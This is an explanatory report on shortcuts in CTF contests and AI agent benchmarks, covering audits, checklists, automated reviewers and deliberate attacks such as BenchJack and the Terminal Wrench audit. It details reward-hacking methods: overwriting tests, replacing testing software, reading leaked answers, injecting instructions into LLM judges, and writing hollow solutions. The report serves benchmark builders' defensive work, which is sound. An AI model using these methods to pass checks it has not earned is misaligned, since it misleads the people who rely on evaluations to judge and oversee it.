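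Readers added examples from attack-defence contests that closely resemble grader gaming. The organisers of these contests regularly connect to each team's services to check that they still work. Some teams learned to recognise this traffic and blocked all other traffic, so their services passed the check but rivals couldn't attack them. One reader, StalkR, recommends making the checks look as much like ordinary players' traffic as possible. If a team can recognise the checks, passing them doesn't show that its service works for other teams.

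StalkR also suggests including one challenge that nobody can solve. Any team that submits its flag must have broken into the organisers' systems. This alarm is easy to set up, although a careful intruder could avoid triggering it by submitting only the flags of solvable challenges.

Coldwind thinks organisers should drop some rules they can't enforce. Many contests used to limit team size, but players can communicate in so many ways that organisers couldn't reliably detect extra members. Most have since abandoned the limit.

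### What organisers do after an unintended solve

Organisers usually accept unintended solutions, and rCTF's *During the CTF* describes penalising creativity as unfair. GitHub took the same view of a 2021 contest in which 54 of nearly 350 players gained write access to a code repository. In its results post, GitHub (2021) praises the variety of approaches. Its favourite came from a player who used the access to submit a change for review and then merge it, as a colleague would.

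The organisers of GPN CTF 2023, a student-run contest, offered a $50 write-up prize for the "Best unintentional solution", according to the contest listing site CTFtime (2023). That was modest next to the $200 prize for the best overall write-up, but such a prize gives players a reason to reveal solutions that organisers might never discover from the scoreboard.

Organisers also have to decide whether to change the challenge. rCTF recommends leaving it alone once any team has solved it, unless it is fundamentally broken. flocto followed this principle with the CHSH game. The first solve had come from replaying, so flocto felt unable to raise the pass mark for everyone else. This treats the teams equally but leaves the shortcut open, and the final scores are weak evidence of who understood the challenge. A benchmark builder can avoid this dilemma by repairing the task and rerunning every model.

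A hurried repair can cause new problems. In another of flocto's challenges, players received a memory dump, a copy of a program's memory at one moment. flocto removed a part that immediately gave away the flag, but the edit also stopped the standard debugging tool from opening the file. Many players got stuck before they could begin. flocto didn't release a fix because other tools could still read the file, but far fewer people solved the challenge than expected.

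If a shortcut makes a challenge trivial, for instance because a configuration error exposes the flag, rCTF suggests publishing a corrected version, called a revenge challenge. The original stays open so that early solvers keep their points. Teams that solved the original properly can usually reuse their work and score again, while teams that took the shortcut have to learn the technique. Comparing the two lists of solvers would give the organisers a rough idea of how many teams relied on the shortcut, although some teams will be missing from the second list because they ran out of time. Authors sometimes use the name more loosely, and flocto applied it to a harder sequel.

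When organisers release a revenge challenge, every team learns that the original has an easier solution. If the source code of both versions is public, players can compare them to see what changed. rCTF's *Common mistakes* therefore recommends encrypting the new files with the original challenge's flag as the password, so that only teams that have solved the original can make the comparison. The announcement still encourages other teams to look for a shortcut in the original, and the encryption prevents them from attempting the corrected version until they have solved the flawed one.

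Organisers who accidentally publish a flag should replace it immediately, according to rCTF. If someone has publicly posted a working exploit, a new flag doesn't help, and Coldwind sees no option but to cancel the challenge.

Organisers should find out what a team did before punishing it. At the 2020 DEF CON finals, a rival accused the team Tea Deliverers of disguising the code of a patch, which the challenge's rules prohibited. The organisers, Order of the Overflow, looked at the file briefly, agreed, and disconnected the team for about six minutes. They later discovered that the team had only compressed the program with a common tool. By then, they had told the same team that this was acceptable. They consider not asking first their major mistake in the case.

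### How many challenges leak

Most published post-mortems describe memorable cases without giving a total, so together they do not provide a field-wide rate of unintended solutions. Of the accounts discussed here that cover a defined set of challenges, only CryptoHack's gives a number, and it is approximate.

| Event | Challenges covered | Organiser's stated total of unintended solutions | Challenges described as having one |
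|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Apocalypse 2021 | 17 in cryptography | "A couple" | *Forge of Empires*, *Wii Phit* |
| amateursCTF 2023 | 13 by one author | None given | *q-CHeSHire's game* (the CHSH game) |
| SDCTF 2024 | 3 by one author | None given | *utf-wait*, *open-source* |
| osu!gaming CTF 2024 | 8 by one author | None given | None mentioned |

If "a couple" means the two challenges that CryptoHack describes, players found unintended solutions to about 12% of that set, even though the organisers had spent roughly a month writing and playtesting it. The figure is a minimum, because it includes only the solutions that players reported. It also counts challenges rather than solves. *Wii Phit* had 38 solves, but the share that bypassed the number theory is unknown, because the organisers heard from only a few of the players who had used the solver.

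The last row covers *osu!gaming CTF 2024 Postmortem*, in which Quintec (2024) reviews eight challenges and expresses regrets about some, such as an unreliable chat service and puzzles that required too much knowledge of a video game, but mentions no unintended solves. There may still have been some that Quintec hadn't heard of, or left out because other problems were more pressing.

Retrospectives are a biased sample and can make leaks look more or less common than they are. Authors are more likely to write about a surprising failure than about a challenge that worked, but they also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. After a commenter complained about the lack of playtesting at SDCTF, sheeptester joked about being "a little more secretive next time". Players may also never tell the organisers how they got a flag, especially while the contest is running and the shortcut gives them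 an advantage.

Public write-ups by players could fill some of the gaps, but they are becoming rarer. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *To Play or Not to Play*, draw on 20 years of experience with ENOFLAG, a university team in Berlin that also runs the annual ENOWARS contest. Players published 11 write-ups of ENOWARS on CTFtime in 2019, but only five in the next six years combined, including one in 2025. Schneider and colleagues report that players increasingly share solutions in closed groups, such as private chat servers. The number of public reports of shortcuts might therefore fall even if challenges allowed shortcuts as often as before.

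To measure the rate of unintended solutions, organisers would have to ask every solving team how it got the flag, then publish the results for all challenges, including those where no unintended solution was found. Contest software can help: Vykopal and colleagues built an open-source extension for CTFd that asks players for feedback immediately after a solve, when they still remember what they did.

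## Inspecting benchmark tasks with checklists and automated reviewers

CTF organisers often learn about shortcuts from players after the event. Benchmark builders can look for shortcuts earlier, because many benchmarks publish their instructions, verifiers and reference solutions, which anyone can read without running an agent. Since 2025, researchers have inspected benchmarks using checklists, panels of engineers, and language models acting as reviewers.

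A verifier can be wrong by accepting work that doesn't do the task, which inflates scores and makes shortcuts possible, or by rejecting work that does, which lowers scores. Several audits combine both errors in a single percentage of "broken" tasks, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is easy to cheat.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from a study of 17 benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws, and their experience building benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won awards at academic conferences. The checklist has 43 items: 10 about tasks, 20 about how verifiers judge results, and 13 about what builders should report.

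Most of the checklist items are meant to ensure one of two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the author wants to test. Outcome validity means that the verifier gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. A leaked answer breaks task validity because an agent without the skill can succeed. An impossible task also breaks it, because an agent with the skill will fail. A weak test breaks outcome validity. In Hamin and Edelman's terms, solution contamination is mostly a failure of task validity, and grader gaming a failure of outcome validity.

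Some task items are routine, such as stating software versions and freezing the environment at release. Others deal directly with shortcuts. Builders should clear away anything left from earlier tasks, keep answers where agents can't reach them, and look into odd results from trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they solve only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. The outcome items depend on the type of verifier. If a verifier searches the agent's answer for a certain phrase, for instance, builders should make sure the agent can't pass by listing every possible answer.

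Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven had shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These are counts of benchmarks, not tasks, and the errors varied greatly in size:

- In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the test files. An agent could therefore score 100% without doing any of the tasks.
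- In KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, the tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory. The reported rate of correct programs was about 31 percentage points too high.
- In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the error went the other way. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 points.

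The researchers also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench. One of the benchmark's checks looked for a command in the database's log without confirming that the database had run it, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. The correction is large, but it comes from a single benchmark. Comparing benchmarks built with and without the checklist would give better evidence of how much it helps.

### An agent that does nothing

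In tau-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should work out from the rules that it has to refuse. The verifier passes the agent on such a task if the database is unchanged at the end.

An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that it passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model passed 35%.

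The reference solution would also have passed, since a proper refusal and a failure to respond end in the same state. Zhu and colleagues treat the case as a failure of task validity in their introduction, because an agent can pass without knowing the ticket rules, but list it under outcome checks in their detailed findings, because the expected state is too easy to produce. Either way, the verifier needs more evidence that the agent understood the rule, such as whether it gave the customer the right reason for refusing.

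Running an empty agent on every task takes few resources and complements running the reference solution, which should pass every task, while the empty agent should pass none. But this check catches only tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Another 2% of the airline tasks accept an agent that prints the entire database, because the verifier only searches the answer for the right text. An empty agent would fail these tasks, so the check would miss the flaw.

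### Eight classes of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, started from reported cases of reward hacking and looked for the security mistake behind each one. They sorted the mistakes into eight classes:

- In an *isolation failure*, the agent and the verifier share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the check.
- When builders have *shipped the answers with the test*, the agent can reach the reference answer in a local file or a public download.
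- *Remote code execution* means that the verifier runs material supplied by the agent as part of its own program.
- *Prompt injection* is possible when a language model acts as the judge and may follow instructions that the agent has put in its answer.
- *Weak string matching* lets an answer pass because it contains the right words, even if it also contains wrong ones.
- An *evaluation logic gap* exists when the verifier checks something easier than the task itself, or skips a check.
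- A verifier that *trusts untrusted output* bases its verdict on a report or file that the agent could have produced or changed.
- *Excessive permissions* give the agent powers that the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights or unrestricted internet access.

One task can have several of these flaws. In SETA task 1219, which involves a build server without a real display, the verifier checked for packages with the right names (a logic gap) and relied on output from a query tool that the agent could replace (untrusted output). The agent's administrator rights made both flaws easier to exploit, but they weren't excessive, because the agent needed them to install a driver. Since the classes overlap, counts of flaws by class depend partly on how the reviewer labels them.

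The same paper turns the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, the handling of agents' input, language-model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. Their checks include running the verifier outside the agent's container and trying an empty agent on every task. The last group covers whether builders have attacked their own evaluation before release and reviewed the scoring code by asking of every input, "what if the agent controlled this?" Asking this about task 1219 would have exposed its weak checks.

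The two checklists can conflict on openness. Zhu and colleagues encourage builders to publish their data and harness, which lets outsiders find flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues count an answer on a public website as a leak if the agent can download it. Builders can satisfy both by publishing the material and restricting internet access during runs, but later models could still learn the answers in training.

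### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that OpenAI kept after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark less than two years later.

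OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the instruction. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instruction. One of these tasks described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

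In most of these cases, the verifier rejects correct work. Wang, Li and colleagues say the audit shows that flawed tests can accept incorrect solutions, which is the reverse of its main finding.

OpenAI excluded tasks that models regularly passed from the audit. This was a good way to find tests that are too strict, because models often fail those tasks, but it left out tasks with lenient tests, which models regularly pass. The 59.4% therefore applies only to the audited tasks, not the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

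OpenAI's second reason was training-data contamination. For at least some tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instruction didn't explicitly request, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Strict tests and contamination make each other worse, because when a test requires an unstated name, a model that has seen the original fix has a large advantage over one that has only understood the bug.

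OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken.

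The engineers and the agent-assisted review disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Automated reviewers may be weakest on the flaws that allow unearned passes, although people and agents may simply have chosen different main problems for tasks that had several.

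### Language models as reviewers

Panels of engineers are slow and expensive, so several groups use language models to review tasks instead. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that shows a model a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings together. The model examines each part, looks for contradictions between them, and merges findings that a single repair would fix. It assigns each finding a severity and a confidence score, and leaves out those with confidence below 0.3.

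Reading a task's instruction, reference solution and evaluation script together matters because each may look correct on its own. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the instruction specified one data file while the reference solution used another. In a second task, the instruction required drugs to be given in a chemical notation, but the evaluation script searched for their ordinary names. Both errors had survived several rounds of human review and are among 12 defects that BenchGuard found and the benchmark's creators confirmed.

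BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provided a more independent test. Experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly. Five models together identified 20, for less than $15 in total.

Of the five models' 383 findings, 272 did not match issues the experts had found. The researchers sorted these in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real errors, covering five distinct problems. The rest included minor clarifications and debatable scientific choices. Requiring three of the five models to agree would have reduced the sorting, but also cut the number of expert issues found from 20 to 11. The confidence levels are not calibrated, so a builder can't accept every finding above some threshold.

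The experts also missed problems. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction didn't mention. All five models detected this, but the expert revision had not addressed it.

BenchGuard mainly looks for errors that hurt honest agents. Its 14 defect types include missing software, vague instructions and judges that reject valid alternatives. A reviewer could report a lenient verifier under one or two of these types, such as wrong numerical tolerances. But no type specifically covers answers the agent can access or evidence it can fake, so a benchmark could get a clean report and still contain many shortcuts.

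*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent collects a benchmark's files in a common format. A second agent inspects each task and rates any problems as minor or major, citing the files that support each finding. The system rated 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks as having a major issue. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use.

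People reviewed 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% including partial matches. If that 73% rate held for all major findings and each flagged task had only one, about 19% of all tasks would have a real major issue. Flagged tasks had 1.6 major findings on average, so the share with at least one real issue is probably higher. The system also missed 7 of the 21 issues for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs, even though it had access to transcripts.

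The 25.7% appears to be mostly tasks that are unfair to agents. The system classes an issue as major if it makes a task unsolvable, and removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. If most of the flagged tasks had given easy credit, removing them would have lowered the scores. The reviewer may also have flagged some tasks that were merely difficult, and removing those would raise scores too.

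Wang, Bianchi and colleagues compared reviews of the task files alone with reviews that also used transcripts. Of the major issues that the transcripts helped to reveal, the file-only review rated an average of 53% as major. Problems that arise while a task is running, such as a change in the environment, appeared only in the transcripts. Leaked tests were mainly visible in the files, so reading the files works better for finding some shortcuts.

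### Testing the submissions that passed

TestJack, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, built for coding benchmarks, looks only for verifiers that accept too much. It starts from submissions that have already passed and checks each one in four steps:

1. An agent breaks the instruction into separate requirements and looks for any that the submission may not meet.
2. It writes a new test for each suspected failure.
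3. It runs the test on both the reference solution and the submission, and keeps it only if the reference solution passes and the submission fails.
4. A second agent compares the test with the instruction and rejects it if it demands something that the instruction doesn't.

The reference solution guards against tests with wrong expectations. The comparison with the instruction prevents TestJack from failing a submission only because it differs from the author's solution. If a test remains after all four steps, the submission has failed a requirement and should not have passed.

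| Benchmark | Passes examined | Unearned passes | Share | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6%, 33.2% |

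The overall figure of 34.4% falls to 18.6% without DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the unearned passes. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because it uses hand-written tests to avoid the weak ones that other benchmarks inherit from open-source projects. Its tasks may have more requirements that an agent can overlook.

SWE-bench Verified's tests are too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. OpenAI found them too strict on at least 16% of tasks, and 7.6% of the passes that TestJack examined were unearned. These errors partly cancel out in an average score, but they don't affect all models equally. A careful model that does more than the tests check gains nothing when they are too lenient and still loses marks when they are too strict.

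Vague instructions are the main source of false alarms. One DeepSWE task asks for a setting that records whether a text window is following new entries, but it doesn't define the setting's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false. All 30 submissions that TestJack examined set it to true, which is just as reasonable. Yao and colleagues excuse a submission if the instruction doesn't state the requirement and most models ignored it. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have unclear instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the rule can also excuse real failures, because models may all overlook the same reasonable requirement.

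A cheaper version of TestJack checks only a few submissions per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the unearned passes that the full version found, for about 15% of the cost. The full version rejected only 49.2% of the passes that the cheaper version rejected, so the cheaper version is more useful for finding tasks to inspect than for correcting scores.

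### From a flaw to its use

A flaw found by inspection doesn't always give an agent a way to earn credit. Unrestricted internet access, according to Wang, Li and colleagues, may be harmless when nothing useful is online but become a shortcut when combined with another flaw. Sometimes reading the verifier's logic is enough to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. Anyone who reads tau-bench's check, for example, can see that an agent will pass by doing nothing. In other cases, someone has to try the exploit, as Wang, Li and colleagues did with BenchJack, an attack program that earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks.

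A working attack doesn't show that agents use the flaw in ordinary runs. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by replacing its tests, but this isn't evidence that any published score was obtained that way. On CVE-Bench, trial runs did show agents using a flaw. Agents kept passing a check that required them to make a web application contact a forbidden server, which led the researchers to discover that agents could contact the server directly. Success rates fell by 10 percentage points when the researchers closed this route.

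Inspectors also miss flaws that become visible only in a particular submission. Yao and colleagues tested this by having a model write extra tests from the task files before it saw any submissions. On three benchmarks, these tests caught only 13.4% of the unearned passes that the full version of TestJack found. An inspection that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

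Even when a pass is proven to be unearned, the agent may not have cheated. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had to move readers' notes from one book record to another and report how many moves had failed because of a conflict. The official tests contained exactly one conflict. The agent's program reported one failure whether there was one conflict or several, so it passed. The program looks written to fit the test, but the example in the instruction also mentioned "one failure", so the agent may have misread the request. Yao and colleagues rejected the pass because the program gave wrong results in other situations, and they made no claim about the model's intent.

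## Attacking benchmarks on purpose to find shortcuts

Two groups attacked benchmarks on a large scale in 2026 to find out which flaws an agent can exploit for credit. Wang, Li and colleagues designed BenchJack to look for a single attack that passes as many of a benchmark's tasks as possible. Zhong and colleagues instead told models to cheat on one task at a time. BenchJack's attack passed every task on Terminal-Bench, while Zhong and colleagues' audit found only about 15% of tasks hackable.

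### How BenchJack builds an attack

BenchJack directs a coding agent, which in these experiments was Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages:

1. In reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions and lists every task. It also maps the places where the verifier reads something that an evaluated agent could have written or changed.
2. In the flaw scan, it looks for each of the eight classes of flaw, with help from standard tools that search code for risky patterns. It records where each flaw is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.
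3. In exploit construction, it writes an attack, runs it against the benchmark and revises it to beat more tasks. A separate check then confirms that the attack follows the rules and lists the tasks it beat.

The attack has to start the benchmark in the official way, use a normal agent set-up and leave the benchmark's files alone until the run begins. It may use only information and actions available to the model being evaluated. Without these rules, BenchJack could edit the scoring code beforehand, which would show nothing about the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues similarly distinguish reward hacking from cheating by a developer, who controls the harness and can give the agent answers no matter what the verifier checks.

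The rules limit what the attack can do, but they let BenchJack write it after reading all the scoring code, which an evaluated model normally can't see. A script usually takes the model's place and sends prepared actions through the benchmark's agent software. A success therefore shows that the benchmark would give full marks to any model that took those actions. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that models might find some of the attacks hard to create.

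### Near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks

BenchJack produced a working attack on all ten benchmarks that Wang, Li and colleagues chose, without solving any tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the attack | Main design error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Files added by the agent could change the reported test results |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | The agent's code could alter the program that reads the test results |
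| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | The agent could write the score file |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | The tests relied on software that the agent could replace |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | The agent could replace the testing software |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | The grader trusted data from the agent's machine |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | The agent's browser could open the answer files |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Public data contained the hidden answers |
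| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | The grader ran the agent's code inside its own program |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | The grader ran the agent's answer as code, in one type of task |

Wang, Li and colleagues describe all of these scores except AgentBench's as near-perfect. The lowest of those nine is SkillsBench's, at just under 90%. The attack failed on nine SkillsBench tasks because of a fault in loading their containers, so those failures aren't evidence that any verifier blocked it.

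Two of the attacks don't fully follow BenchJack's own rules. One is the attack on WebArena, which uses a language model to judge some answers. The script that replaced the agent's model also received the judge's questions and answered them favourably. An evaluated model couldn't do that, so some of the 812 passes break the rules. The 335 tasks that WebArena scores only by matching text aren't affected, because the attack took those answers from files that the browser could open.

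On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, the attack downloaded the public data from which the builders had made their hidden test sets. They had split the data in a reproducible way, so anyone with the original could reconstruct the answers. The attack broke BenchJack's instruction not to download files to cheat, but the leak is real because the containers had unrestricted internet access and an agent under evaluation could have done the same.

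### Why one flaw in the harness can outweigh hundreds

BenchJack recorded 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks. This count is weaker evidence than the scores because it comes from the scan, and the attacks confirmed only the flaws they exploited. Most of the recorded flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent can properly solve 40. Fifteen of the tasks each have their own flaw, spread evenly, so about nine are in tasks the agent can't solve. If it exploits all nine, its score rises from 40% to 49%. A single flaw in the harness that all the tasks share could raise the score to 100%.

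OSWorld includes some deliberately impossible tasks, which an agent passes if its last action is to declare the task impossible. An agent that did this every time would pass 30 tasks, or 8% of the benchmark, without attempting anything. A more serious flaw was in the check for one other task, where the grader ran text from the agent's machine as code. An agent could use this to take control of the grading program and change the scores of all the other tasks.

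A flaw in the harness is also easier for an agent to exploit, because the same shortcut works on every task, while a task-specific shortcut has to be worked out from the task. In training, a model that found a harness-wide shortcut once could earn a reward for using it on every task, so training would quickly reinforce it.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how far an agent could inflate its score. Wang, Li and colleagues found relatively few isolation failures, in which the agent and verifier share an environment, but these tended to make every task exploitable. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was an isolation failure, trust in output that the agent could alter, or both. A builder with limited time should look for these two flaws before checking the wording of individual tests.

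Bercovich and colleagues, who describe the data from the other audit, consider its shortcuts harder to patch because they are specific to each task. A benchmark with 300 such tasks might need 300 separate repairs.

### The Terminal Wrench audit

Zhong and colleagues gave their attackers much less information. Each attacker received a task's ordinary instruction and was told to pass the verifier without solving the task, but it did not receive the verifier's code. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The 1,968 tasks came from five collections of command-line tasks, and the dataset of successful hacks is called Terminal Wrench.

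The audit had two rounds, according to Bercovich and colleagues. More than 40,000 attempts in the first round produced 395 candidate tasks. The attackers then made further attempts on those candidates, and the researchers confirmed which were hackable through automated classification and manual spot checks. Zhong and colleagues put the number of hackable tasks at 323, or 16% of the total. The share is about 17% if the total counts tasks that appear in more than one collection only once.

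In Bercovich and colleagues' slightly higher count, the rate ranged from 13% in OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 24% in Terminal-Bench Pro. The rate for SETA's tasks, which a language model wrote, was only slightly higher than for the hand-written tasks of the original Terminal-Bench (17.5% compared with 15.5%). The original has only 233 tasks, so this difference could be due to chance.

#### Checks on the 16%

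Attackers sometimes solved a task properly despite their instructions, so only the runs that the judging model classified as hacks (3,632 of the 4,848 passes, or 75%) counted towards the 323 tasks. Most tasks in the dataset have several recorded hacks, so one mistaken verdict would usually not change the total.

The researchers also manually reviewed the first 49 tasks in which the judge had found a hack, and found no false positives. If these tasks were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6%, or 19 of the 323 tasks. They were not chosen at random, so this limit is less certain, but the review still makes it unlikely that false positives make up a large part of the 16%. The review did not check for hackable tasks that the audit missed.

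The 75% average hides large differences between the attackers:

| Attacker | Passing runs | Classed as hacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,146 | 1,119 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,169 | 1,018 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,533 | 1,495 | 98% |

Nearly half of Opus's passes were proper solutions, even though it was told to cheat. It may have been less prone to cheating, or some tasks may have been easier for it to solve than to hack. An audit that used only Opus could have missed shortcuts that Gemini took.

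#### How the attackers passed

About 62% of the hacks were hollow solutions, which pass the tests but contain no meaningful logic. In another common type, the agent made up the expected output instead of computing it. A run can belong to both categories.

One task was to write a program that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports on their health. The names of the test files revealed which disks were healthy, and an agent wrote a program that used the names and ignored the data. In another task, the agent had to monitor network traffic to find an application's suspicious requests. The verifier checked only the list of addresses, and the agent found these by reading the application's source code. Reading the code would be sensible in a real investigation, but it counts as a shortcut here because the task author wanted to test traffic analysis.

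In about 15% of the hacks, the agent read the verifier's code or the answers. The researchers had not supplied these, but the task author had left them where the agent could reach them.

### 13 of 89 and 241 of 241

The two audits' results for Terminal-Bench look contradictory. Zhong and colleagues found that 13 of the 89 tasks (15%) in version 2.0 were hackable. Wang, Li and colleagues report that one attack passed all 241 tasks.

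| | Zhong and colleagues | Wang, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker could read | The instruction and the task's working environment | The benchmark's code, including the verifier |
| Target | One task at a time | The shared way of running tests |
| Who carried out the attack | A model that had to find its own shortcut | A script with prepared actions |
| Tasks beaten | 13 of 89 | 241 of 241 |

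The two groups may have attacked different versions of Terminal-Bench. Wang, Li and colleagues list it with 89 tasks, the size of version 2.0, but their detailed results give 241. According to Terminal-Bench's launch page, the original benchmark started with 80 tasks and was still growing. Bercovich and colleagues count 233 tasks in it. The 241 tasks therefore probably come from a later state of the original, though this isn't clear from Wang, Li and colleagues' paper.

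However, a difference in version would not explain the gap between roughly 15% and BenchJack's 100%. Bercovich and colleagues found 36 of 233 tasks hackable in the original and 14 of 89 in version 2.0, which is between 15% and 16% in each. The two versions also share 88 tasks.

The design of the test procedure explains most of the gap. Terminal-Bench copies the tests into the container after the agent has finished, so the agent can't normally read them. But the tests then run in the same container, using software that an agent with administrator rights could have replaced, so the result isn't protected. BenchJack could find this weakness because it read the code that runs the tests. An attacker looking at one task sees only a machine and an instruction, and is more likely to look for a weakness in that task.

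Another experiment by Zhong and colleagues supports this explanation. They took 77 tasks from the original Terminal-Bench and version 2.0, all of which a model could solve, and collected eight attacks that human researchers had described publicly. Each attack tampers with the environment or software the verifier depends on. Gemini 3.1 Pro received a description of one attack at a time, but still not the verifier's code. The earlier audit had found 28 of the tasks hackable. With the descriptions, Gemini hacked all 77 at least once over three runs, before the researchers made any repairs. Gemini had more attempts at each task than a single attack would allow, but the same model without descriptions never reached 100%.

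Even with a description of the attack, only about 52% of attempts passed the verifier. One of the eight attacks closely resembles the one BenchJack used on Terminal-Bench. Gemini succeeded with it in 32% of attempts, while BenchJack's prepared script passed every task. A model given a description still has to adapt the attack to the machine it is working on and carry it out without errors.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 15% is a minimum estimate of how many tasks capable models can cheat on when told to, without inside knowledge. The 100% is the share of tasks whose results depend on the agent not tampering with the testing software. The second figure matters more when choosing a benchmark for training, because a model gets many thousands of attempts during training and needs to find the shared weakness only once.

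#### Later versions of Terminal-Bench

Neither figure automatically applies to later versions. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026, but Terminal-Bench (2026) attributes the problems to changes in outside software, insufficient computing resources, and instructions that didn't match the tests. None of these causes involves shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which uses version 2.1 for experiments, nevertheless says the revision left it with fewer unknown hacks. Rewriting tests may have removed some shortcuts, but confirming that would take another audit.

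Terminal-Bench 3.0 changes the design that BenchJack exploited. According to its announcement, the harness copies the agent's finished work into a separate container and runs the verifier there. Reviewers also run a cheating agent against proposed tasks before accepting them. Task-specific shortcuts can survive the separation, because a program that only appears to do the task can still pass the verifier after being copied.

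### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack that succeeds within the rules proves that a shortcut exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the task is sound. The outcome also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes, how willing it is to look for shortcuts, and what it knows.

Further attempts exposed more hackable tasks among the 77 from Terminal-Bench. The audit had found 28. Gemini 3.1 Pro later made three attempts at each task without any description of an attack and hacked 36, counting only attempts that a language model judged to be real hacks. Combining all three runs of the experiment, with up to nine attempts per task, raised the number to 51. The original audit had missed at least 23 of those tasks.

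Like playtesters, attackers easily miss a shortcut that is hard to notice. An attacker with a 5% chance of finding it on each attempt will fail to find it in nine attempts about 63% of the time. Anyone who reports that a task "resisted attack" should therefore say which models attacked it and how many attempts they made.

Access to the verifier's code can reveal attacks that repeated guessing doesn't. One KernelBench task asks for a faster version of a GPU program, and the score is the reference program's running time divided by the agent's. Attackers who could read the verifier noticed that they could raise the score by slowing the reference, and they succeeded twice. One of these attacks produced a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. In 49 attempts without the code, no attacker used this idea, although the scoring formula alone might have suggested it.

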